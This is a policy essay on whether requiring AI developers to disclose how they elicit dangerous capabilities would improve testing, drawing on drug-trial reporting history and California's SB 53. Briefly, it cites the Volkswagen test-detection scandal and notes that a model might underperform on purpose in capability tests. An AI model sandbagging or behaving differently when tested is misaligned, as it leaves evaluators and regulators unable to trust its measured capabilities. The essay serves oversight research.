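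If officials read everything at the developer's offices, the regulator would hold no copies that could be stolen, but it would struggle to compare companies or return to a test a year later. The AI Act creates a similar tension by requiring officials to delete information they no longer need. As a compromise, the developer could keep the sensitive files and give the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Officials could later inspect the original and confirm that nobody had changed it.

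### What happened when outsiders read the Tamiflu trials

Tamiflu, Roche's influenza drug, is a useful test case for whether a regulator's access is enough. Governments spent billions of dollars stockpiling it, partly because they believed it would prevent complications and keep people out of hospital. Much of the support for this belief came from a 2003 paper by Laurent Kaiser and colleagues, which pooled ten Roche-funded trials, only two of which had appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

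Regulators had seen more than the journals had published, but they reached different conclusions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had detailed trial data, and Tamiflu's American label stated that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications. The European Medicines Agency, which didn't have complete reports on all the trials, accepted that Tamiflu reduced some complications. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also told doctors that Tamiflu could reduce complications, despite the FDA's more cautious position.

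Reviewers at Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, had relied on the Kaiser paper too. In 2009, the Japanese paediatrician Keiji Hayashi pointed out that the reviewers hadn't seen most of the trials behind it. They began asking for the full clinical study reports, which describe a trial's plan, methods and results in far more detail than a journal article. They got partial reports from the European Medicines Agency and, in 2013, full ones from Roche.

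Their 2014 review, led by Tom Jefferson, covered 20 trials of Tamiflu. It found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It found no significant effect on hospital admissions and no good evidence of fewer serious complications. The apparent reduction in pneumonia depended on cases that the trials had not properly confirmed. The drug also caused nausea and vomiting.

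The argument continued after the full reports came out. In 2015, Joanna Dobson and colleagues published an analysis of individual patients' data in *The Lancet*, funded by a foundation that Roche had supported. They found fewer hospital admissions and fewer chest complications needing antibiotics among patients who really had influenza. But by then, other researchers could examine the evidence both sides were arguing about.

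The FDA's experience is the most relevant to AI. The agency had the data and took a cautious view of the drug, but that view had limited influence on doctors and on the governments buying it. A regulator that privately concludes that a developer's bioweapons test was weak could have similarly limited influence unless it publishes its conclusion and reasons. The European experience shows that a regulator may not ask for all the evidence it could get.

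The comparison with AI fails in several ways, and they don't all point in the same direction:

- **What a rereading can find.** The Cochrane reviewers were looking for overstated benefits, and the trial records could reveal them. An AI developer is more likely to understate a dangerous capability, and its records can't rule that out.
- **Repeating the test.** Few outsiders could afford to repeat a large drug trial. An evaluator with access to an AI model can run a better test in days or weeks, so access to the model can partly replace access to the files.
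- **Danger.** Trial reports can expose patients' private details and a company's secrets, but they don't help anyone build a weapon. The case for publishing them in full therefore doesn't extend to a fine-tuning dataset for dangerous biology.
- **Speed.** More than four years passed between Hayashi's objection and the 2014 review. By then, an AI model would be obsolete, though a mistake in the method could have spread to its successors.

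McCaslin and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning for AI testing. The company's software detected official laboratory tests and reduced emissions while they lasted. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring cars on the road, without seeing the company's files. Outsiders can also test AI models after release, but safeguards may hide what a model could do for someone who got past them. Those tests would also come too late to affect the decision to release the model.

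### Who could contradict the developer?

Several proposals are meant to protect sensitive details without relying on the regulator alone. They differ most in who would have enough information to disagree with the developer and in whether the public would learn of the disagreement.

Kolt and colleagues propose that only governments see how a developer builds its models and plans to use them. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that report their own. In biosecurity, the shared information would include scaffolds, fine-tuning methods, and the size and skills of the testing team.

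Rivals and experts would be well placed to spot a missing tool or an unsuitable dataset. But developers would give competitors some of the methods they most want to protect, even though the paper's framework would generally withhold commercially sensitive information from rivals. The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap. It suggests removing companies' names from some shared reports, which would protect their reputations but make it harder for an expert to link a weak test to a particular model. The framework also gives the public no direct part in checking the results.

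STREAM keeps most of the reporting public and uses attestations to cover sensitive details. An outside body, such as a government AI institute, provides a statement for the model report, and the developer must confirm which information it shared with that body. This is a sensible way to cover what the public report leaves out, and Reed and colleagues note that several developers already share many details of their tests with such institutes.

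However, STREAM doesn't specify what an attestation must include about elicitation. A reviewer could write "We reviewed the methods and found them appropriate" after an afternoon's reading or a month of testing. A useful attestation would include what the reviewing body saw, what it asked for and didn't get, how long it had, whether it ran the model, and whether it knew of an easy way to raise the score. The body should also be free to publish its attestation without the developer's approval, because a developer that controls publication can withhold a critical attestation and look for a more favorable reviewer.

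Charnock and colleagues' proposal for outside evaluators has three levels of access:

- **AL1:** evaluators can question the model and read its answers, with minimal information about it.
- **AL2:** they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words, and get substantial information.
- **AL3:** they have full access to its internal workings, can fine-tune it, and get comprehensive information.

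An evaluator with the highest level of access could not only criticise the developer's fine-tuning but also try better data and measure how much the score rose. Time matters as much as access. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest period in the paper's range is more than 20 business days.

The proposal suggests that the lowest level of access might be enough for a model that poses little systemic risk, but this is circular if the developer's own tests are the main evidence that the risk is low, as they may be. If the tests showed low risk because elicitation was weak, evaluators would get the least access to a model that needed closer checking. A regulator could reduce this problem by giving evaluators the highest level of access to some low-scoring models, chosen at random.

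For models that companies use internally, Charnock and colleagues propose a public summary and a more detailed confidential report for regulators or trusted evaluators. Companies would report at least every 90 days, and sooner after a significant change. The reports would cover models that outsiders can't test at all. Their proposed questions cover benchmark scores but not the prompts or scaffolds used to get them, so a regulator would have to add questions about those. For now, companies would decide what belongs in the public version.

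*4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the least intrusive proposal. It suggests that a company should tell the public when it first observes a major new capability. The company wouldn't have to explain how it achieved this, and a federal institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

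One proposal would have companies announce the capabilities they observe, which would give the public early warning while protecting almost every trade secret. But this can't reveal poor elicitation, because a company that tests badly won't observe the capability and so won't announce it. The proposal also includes protection for whistleblowers and redacted public safety cases, in which companies explain why their models won't cause a catastrophe. These would give outsiders and employees a better chance to challenge a mistaken claim of safety.

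| Design | What the public sees | Who sees the methods | Who can contradict the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different reports for different recipients | Nothing specified | Government; for biosecurity tests, also independent experts and participating developers | All of these recipients, though mostly in private |
| STREAM with attestations | Most details, and the outside body's statement | The outside body, for details withheld from the public | Readers, on what is public; the outside body, on the rest |
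| Graded access for evaluators | Whatever the evaluator may publish | Evaluators, to a degree that depends on the level | Evaluators, most convincingly if they can fine-tune the model |
| Reports on internal models | A high-level summary | Regulators or trusted evaluators, if they ask for the methods | Regulators or evaluators; employees, if protected |
| Announcing capabilities only | That a capability exists, and a redacted safety case | Nobody outside the company | Whistleblowers; outside scientists, on the published part of the safety case |

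## Would a disclosure duty improve testing?

A disclosure duty would probably make developers' reports more complete and might make their testing somewhat better, but nobody has measured its effect on AI testing. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where a law on reporting clinical trials worked well for some sponsors and poorly for others. There is less evidence on whether reporting rules improved the trials themselves, and it is contradictory.

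### How reporting could raise effort

A developer that expects experts to read its methods has a reason to fix obvious faults first. If it had to report that testers made three attempts per task with a broken search tool, the testing would look weak even if the score was reassuring.

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that after OpenAI published biology tests for its o1-preview model, an independent analyst praised the company for sharing them but couldn't tell from the results whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk. The analyst added, "And I don't know if OpenAI can tell either." Under a voluntary system, a company that publishes more gives critics more to criticize, which puts it at a disadvantage. Requiring every large developer to disclose would remove most of that disadvantage.

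If all developers reported attempts and token limits in the same form, a regulator or journalist could also see who had tested least. Testers could learn from each other too. A tester who read that another company's scaffold was discarding the model's reasoning could quickly check their own for the same problem.

Liability for false statements could improve testing or make reports less informative. A company's lawyers might ask the testers for evidence before approving a sentence about the model's limits, or they might delete the sentence because a short, vague report is the easiest kind to defend.

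### How developers could comply without testing better

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe three weaknesses in training data disclosure laws. The disclosures a law requires may not serve its stated goal, officials may not enforce them, and developers may comply fully without changing what they do. A disclosure law on elicitation could have the same weaknesses. SB 53 already has the first, because the summary of results it requires doesn't let a reader judge how hard the testers tried.

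*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) shows that AI developers may explain changes to their safety frameworks while revealing little about them. Zhu compared successive versions of these documents and looked for every commitment that had changed materially. For 64% of those changes, the company's own account of the revision did not state both what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the right topic counts as disclosure. Weakened commitments went unannounced more often than strengthened ones (70% against 52%). The exact percentages deserve some caution because an AI model did the first round of coding and no human apart from Zhu checked it independently.

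California requires developers to justify such changes, but they can give a general reason for a revision without listing what they removed. Zhu recommends requiring the list. The same lesson applies to test reports. Requiring developers to report the number of attempts will produce a specific figure, whereas a requirement to "explain their elicitation approach" will probably produce only a general discussion.

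Developers could also run fewer tests, so they have less to report and fewer awkward results to explain. Drug companies can't easily do this because they need trials to get a drug approved. An AI developer in California needs no approval, and it chooses which tests to commit to in its own framework. Zhu found that 75% of the traced changes to frameworks weakened or removed a commitment. This shows that developers readily weaken their commitments, though not that reporting laws caused them to do so.

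A developer might also run many tests and report only the convenient ones. *Evaluation Cards* calls this a "file-drawer" risk and includes questions about unreported tests, including any on earlier versions of the model. A legal duty would need similar questions, because a developer could describe every reported test in full and still give an unrepresentative picture of its testing.

Fixed lists also go out of date. A form designed for question-and-answer tests would have no box for an agent's restarts or the compaction of its old messages. If the list were written into law, developers might spend years reporting settings that no longer mattered and omitting ones that did. Requiring minimum effort figures would be worse, because developers could pad them.

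### What it would cost

Good cost figures for AI reporting don't seem to exist. Charnock and colleagues expect each report on a company's internal use of its models to cost comparatively little after the initial set-up, because developers already produce much of the material. However, they did not analyse the staff time or money involved.

A rough calculation suggests that companies could afford to write the reports. If five people spent two weeks on a report at $200 an hour, including overheads, it would take 400 hours and cost $80,000. That is 0.016% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that California counts as large. The assumptions are invented, but the cost would still be small if it were ten times higher.

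Delay is a more serious drawback. A company under commercial pressure may not want to wait the month or so that METR's full evaluation method takes. Some of this delay would come from better testing, which is the purpose of the duty. The rest would come from paperwork, which would be counterproductive if the few specialists who run the tests had to stop testing to write it.

Legislators could let developers file details after release, but reviewers then couldn't influence the decision to release. Transformer reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and that in the meantime outsiders couldn't tell whether it had done any safety testing. A confidential filing before release, followed by a public report, would avoid most of that problem.

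### What happened when the law required trial results

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last follow-up for each trial's main outcome. Disputes over which trials the law covered lasted until a detailed federal rule took effect in 2017.

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre searched the whole registry and found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of these trials, and on time or late for 63.8%. The on-time share had stopped improving in July 2018.

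After adjusting for other differences, industry sponsors' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. The sponsors with the most registered trials had almost 12 times the odds of the smallest ones. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4% of its own trials on time. DeVito and colleagues suggest that the apparent lack of enforcement may explain much of the non-compliance.

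Even mild enforcement seems to help. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, obtained every preliminary warning the FDA sent between 2013 and April 2021. Only 57 concerned missing results. More than 90% of the recipients had supplied the missing information by August 2021, typically within about three weeks of the warning. The study had no comparison group, and the FDA chose whom to warn, but three weeks is fast for sponsors that had already missed a legal deadline.

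The FDA rarely used this tool, and the gap persisted. In March 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers after an internal analysis found no results for 29.6% of the studies that very likely had to report them (FDA, 2026). It could have fined violators up to $10,000 a day but had fined nobody in the previous five years, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. The FDA's commissioner accused companies of suppressing bad results, but FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* attributes most failures to disorganisation. If that is right, a regulator could achieve a lot by sending prompt reminders, without fines.

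Reporting improved most in a group of trials that supported FDA approval of psychiatric and neurological drugs. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials from before and after the 2007 law. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 earlier trials and all 41 of the later ones. Among the earlier trials, 29 had failed to show a clear benefit, and 17 of those went unpublished or appeared with a misleading interpretation. Of the six later trials that failed to show a clear benefit, only one did. The rise in posted results is far too large for chance to explain, but chance could explain the drop in unpublished or misleading trials because the later group is so small.

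### Did a reporting checklist help?

CONSORT is a checklist for articles about randomised trials, first published in 1996. It lists what authors should report, such as how they assigned patients to treatments and how they chose the number of patients. Many medical journals endorse it.

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Articles in journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than those in other journals on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, although only five of the differences were statistically significant at the strict level the reviewers used. For instance, articles in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe properly how researchers hid upcoming treatment assignments from the people enrolling patients.

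None of those evaluations was a randomised experiment, so better journals may be more likely both to endorse CONSORT and to publish careful authors. Three of the five reviewers were on CONSORT's executive, but they acknowledged that reporting remained inadequate and that many journals endorsed the checklist without making clear how authors should use it.

A later randomised trial (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016, *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*) was less encouraging. It recruited authors revising articles for 46 journals. One group received a checklist tailored to its type of trial, while the other received only a tool for drawing a diagram of patients' progress through the study. In the 197 articles analysed, the checklist group reported 51% of the most important items, compared with 47% in the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference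 ran from 2 percentage points worse to 10 points better with the checklist.

The researchers had planned to detect a 15-point gain, so the checklist probably didn't produce one that large, though it may have helped a little. For more than a fifth of the articles, the authors had picked the wrong category for their trial or missed the right one. AI developers could make the same mistake if a disclosure form had separate versions for agents, red-teaming and uplift studies.

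In that experiment, authors got the checklist after they had finished their trials, when they could improve only the write-up. A developer that first sees its reporting form a week before release is in the same position. It can describe a missing tool honestly, but it may have no time to add the tool and repeat the test.

### Did the trials themselves get better?

Rules that apply before a study starts may have more influence on how researchers conduct it. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials that one US government institute funded to test drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.

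All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their main outcome in advance. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, which the researchers might have presented as the main result if they hadn't already registered one. Other things changed around 2000, so the comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop. But Kaplan and Irvin checked several rival explanations, such as a shift from placebos to tougher comparisons, and found little support for them.

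In cancer research, by contrast, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new drugs were at least as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. Better reporting can also coexist with poor methods, as the title of another study indicates: *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability*. Complete AI test reports might likewise show readers that the testing was still weak, which would be useful to know but wouldn't be an improvement in testing.

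### The general case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are prominent critics of mandated disclosure in general. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, the two argue that most people find the resulting volume of information neither comprehensible nor useful. A borrower with a thick packet of loan documents won't make a better decision because a new law adds four pages, and the extra pages might make the important ones harder to find.

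Disclosure can also take the place of stronger rules, because a legislature that has required reports on AI tests may feel it has dealt with AI risk. Shen and colleagues cite the scholar Zalnieriute's warning about "transparency-washing", in which published information creates the illusion of real change and so serves the interests of large technology companies.

Whether a disclosure duty improves testing probably depends a great deal on who the disclosures are meant for. Fung and colleagues studied 18 transparency policies and found that poor information and loopholes often made them ineffective or even counterproductive. But they concluded that disclosure can work if legislators design it around the people who will use it and make it sustainable. Few members of the public will read a table of token limits, but they can still benefit if a dozen evaluators read it and one notices that a tenth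 of the runs ended at the limit.

Collecting the information may also change behaviour before anyone reads the report. A manager who has to sign a form saying that two people spent three days on a bioweapons test may decide to give them two more weeks. This effect is plausible, but the trial studies don't isolate it.

The critique still partly applies to expert readers, because their time is scarce. If each developer sends hundreds of pages for every release, the small evaluation team at the EU's AI Office could, despite its expertise, receive more than it has time to read, as borrowers do. Short, standard entries with the logs available on request would be easier to use than long narratives.

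### Which findings apply to AI

Most developers would probably file on time, because only a few companies would have to report on frontier models and they resemble the large, experienced drug sponsors that complied best with trial reporting rules. It is much less certain that their reports would reveal weak testing, since no registry can show that a developer missed a good prompt in the way the FDA can see that a trial has no results.

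| Finding from medicine | Reason it may apply to AI | Reason it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Large, experienced sponsors report more reliably | The duty would cover only large companies | Filing a report is easier than filing a useful one |
| Warnings get missing results posted quickly | A regulator could check every developer | Officials may not recognise what is missing from a vague report |
| A late checklist adds little | Developers also finish reports close to release | The form would have legal force, unlike the checklist in the experiment |
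| Registering outcomes in advance may limit selective claims | A written test plan would make it harder to choose the most convenient result | A developer could register a weak plan and follow it |

Trial registration makes it harder for a drug sponsor to search for a positive result. An AI developer may instead prefer a negative result, showing that its model lacks a capability, and can get one by making less effort to elicit that capability. An AI test plan therefore needs to specify what testers will try before they accept a low score, as well as how they will calculate the score.

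### Is disclosure alone too weak?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would go much further than disclosure. Their paper, *Declare and Justify*, starts from the assumptions behind a claim that a model is safe because it failed a test of dangerous abilities. The claim assumes that the testers thought of all the relevant threats, chose tasks that a dangerous model couldn't fail, and elicited the model's abilities adequately. Forecasts about future models also assume, for example, that the early signs of a danger will come long enough before the danger itself.

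Under their proposal, developers would publish these assumptions and justify them, except where publication would be unsafe. Outside experts would then review the justifications. Regulation could halt development, and some kinds of deployment, if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger or the developer couldn't justify its assumptions.

Under a pure reporting rule, a developer can publish a low score, accurately describe the poor methods that produced it and release the model. Barnett and Thiergart's rule would change the incentive behind weak testing, because the developer would have to persuade experts that the score was close to what the relevant attacker could achieve.

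Barnett and Thiergart think developers could justify assuming that their tests draw out enough of a model's capabilities when the concern is misuse by people. This is particularly so if testers can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training while the public gets only monitored access, which gives testers an advantage over attackers. For a model that might cause harm on its own, testers would have to get close to the model's true limit, and the model might underperform on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could justify the assumption in that case at present.

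A strict version of the rule might therefore stop frontier development now. People who think the danger is severe could accept that, but those who think current models are mostly harmless would see it as proof that the standard is impossible to meet. A legislature could instead impose a milder consequence, such as requiring the safeguards that would apply if the model had crossed the threshold. Either way, someone has to decide what counts as adequate, and few people are qualified to do it.

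Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes a related case against using SB 53 as a federal standard. It argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" because the law has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their promises and sets no minimum for what they must promise, so a company could in effect announce that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk. The law also does not require a company that finds a serious danger in a deployed model to reduce it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent" where demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance are necessary.

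These criticisms correctly describe the limits of reporting but are weaker as reasons to skip it, because an auditor needs a record of the prompts, tools and attempts before it can verify anything about them.

### Are detailed rules premature?

One objection to a disclosure duty is that legislators would be writing detailed rules for a field that hasn't settled its methods. The AI Security Institute and METR both treat their own guidance on elicitation as provisional. If experts can't agree on what good elicitation looks like, a law could lock in mediocre methods and pull skilled staff away from developing better ones.

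This is a strong argument against telling developers how to test, but a weaker one against asking them what they did. A rule that requires developers to name their scaffold doesn't favour any scaffold. Disclosure is also more useful when methods vary, as they do now, because readers can't assume that everyone tested the same way. But reporting rules do influence practice. If a team must report its number of attempts but not its prompt design, it may spend its next week running more attempts instead of improving its prompts.

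Lawmakers could limit that risk by putting the general duty in the law and letting an agency revise the list. ARI wants any federal law to let an agency change which elements companies must report, because Congress can take years to update a statute even when everyone agrees it needs updating. Developers might object that a changing list is expensive to follow, so the agency would need to give notice of changes and keep the core items stable.

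CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state laws close to existing industry practice have passed, while the most demanding bills have failed. This suggests that legislators will accept modest rules, and that the first binding duty on elicitation will resemble what the more open developers already publish. It provides little evidence about which rules would work.

### What data on SB 53 could show

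Researchers can use SB 53 to compare testing before and after a disclosure law. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), the law's main publication duties began on 1 January 2026, and anonymised state reports and annual reviews begin a year later. The anonymised reports probably won't help much in comparing developers, so researchers will need to rely mostly on what the companies publish themselves.

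Researchers already have a baseline for measuring the effect of a disclosure duty. Reed and colleagues graded three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard, and the same graders could apply it to reports from 2026 and 2027. Zhu's archive holds 43 versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, with a digital fingerprint for each file, so researchers can check whether commitments to test became weaker after the law made them enforceable. Researchers could also count the dangerous-capability tests reported for each model to see whether developers had started to report fewer.

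The comparison would be hard to interpret because companies knew from September 2025 that the law was coming, and the EU's rules were taking effect in the same period. SB 53 doesn't require smaller frontier developers to publish test summaries, so they could serve as a comparison group, much as *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability* separates later trials that FDAAA covered from those it didn't. But smaller developers differ from large ones in many other ways.

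There are also very few companies to study, so a modest effect could easily go unnoticed. If six developers were each equally likely to improve or get worse for unrelated reasons, at least five of the six would move in the same direction about 22% of the time, and all six would do so about 3% of the time.

Proving that testing had improved would take more than fuller reports. Independent evaluators would need to test models from before and after the law, using only methods that were available when each model came out, and compare their scores with the developers'. If the typical difference between the two sets of scores fell from 20 points to 5 after the law, developers had probably become better at eliciting their models' abilities, though the law might not be the reason. The evaluators would also need access to versions without safeguards, which SB 53 doesn't give them.

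SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose how they elicit capabilities, so if their elicitation stays the same under that law, this will reveal little about whether a disclosure duty would improve it.
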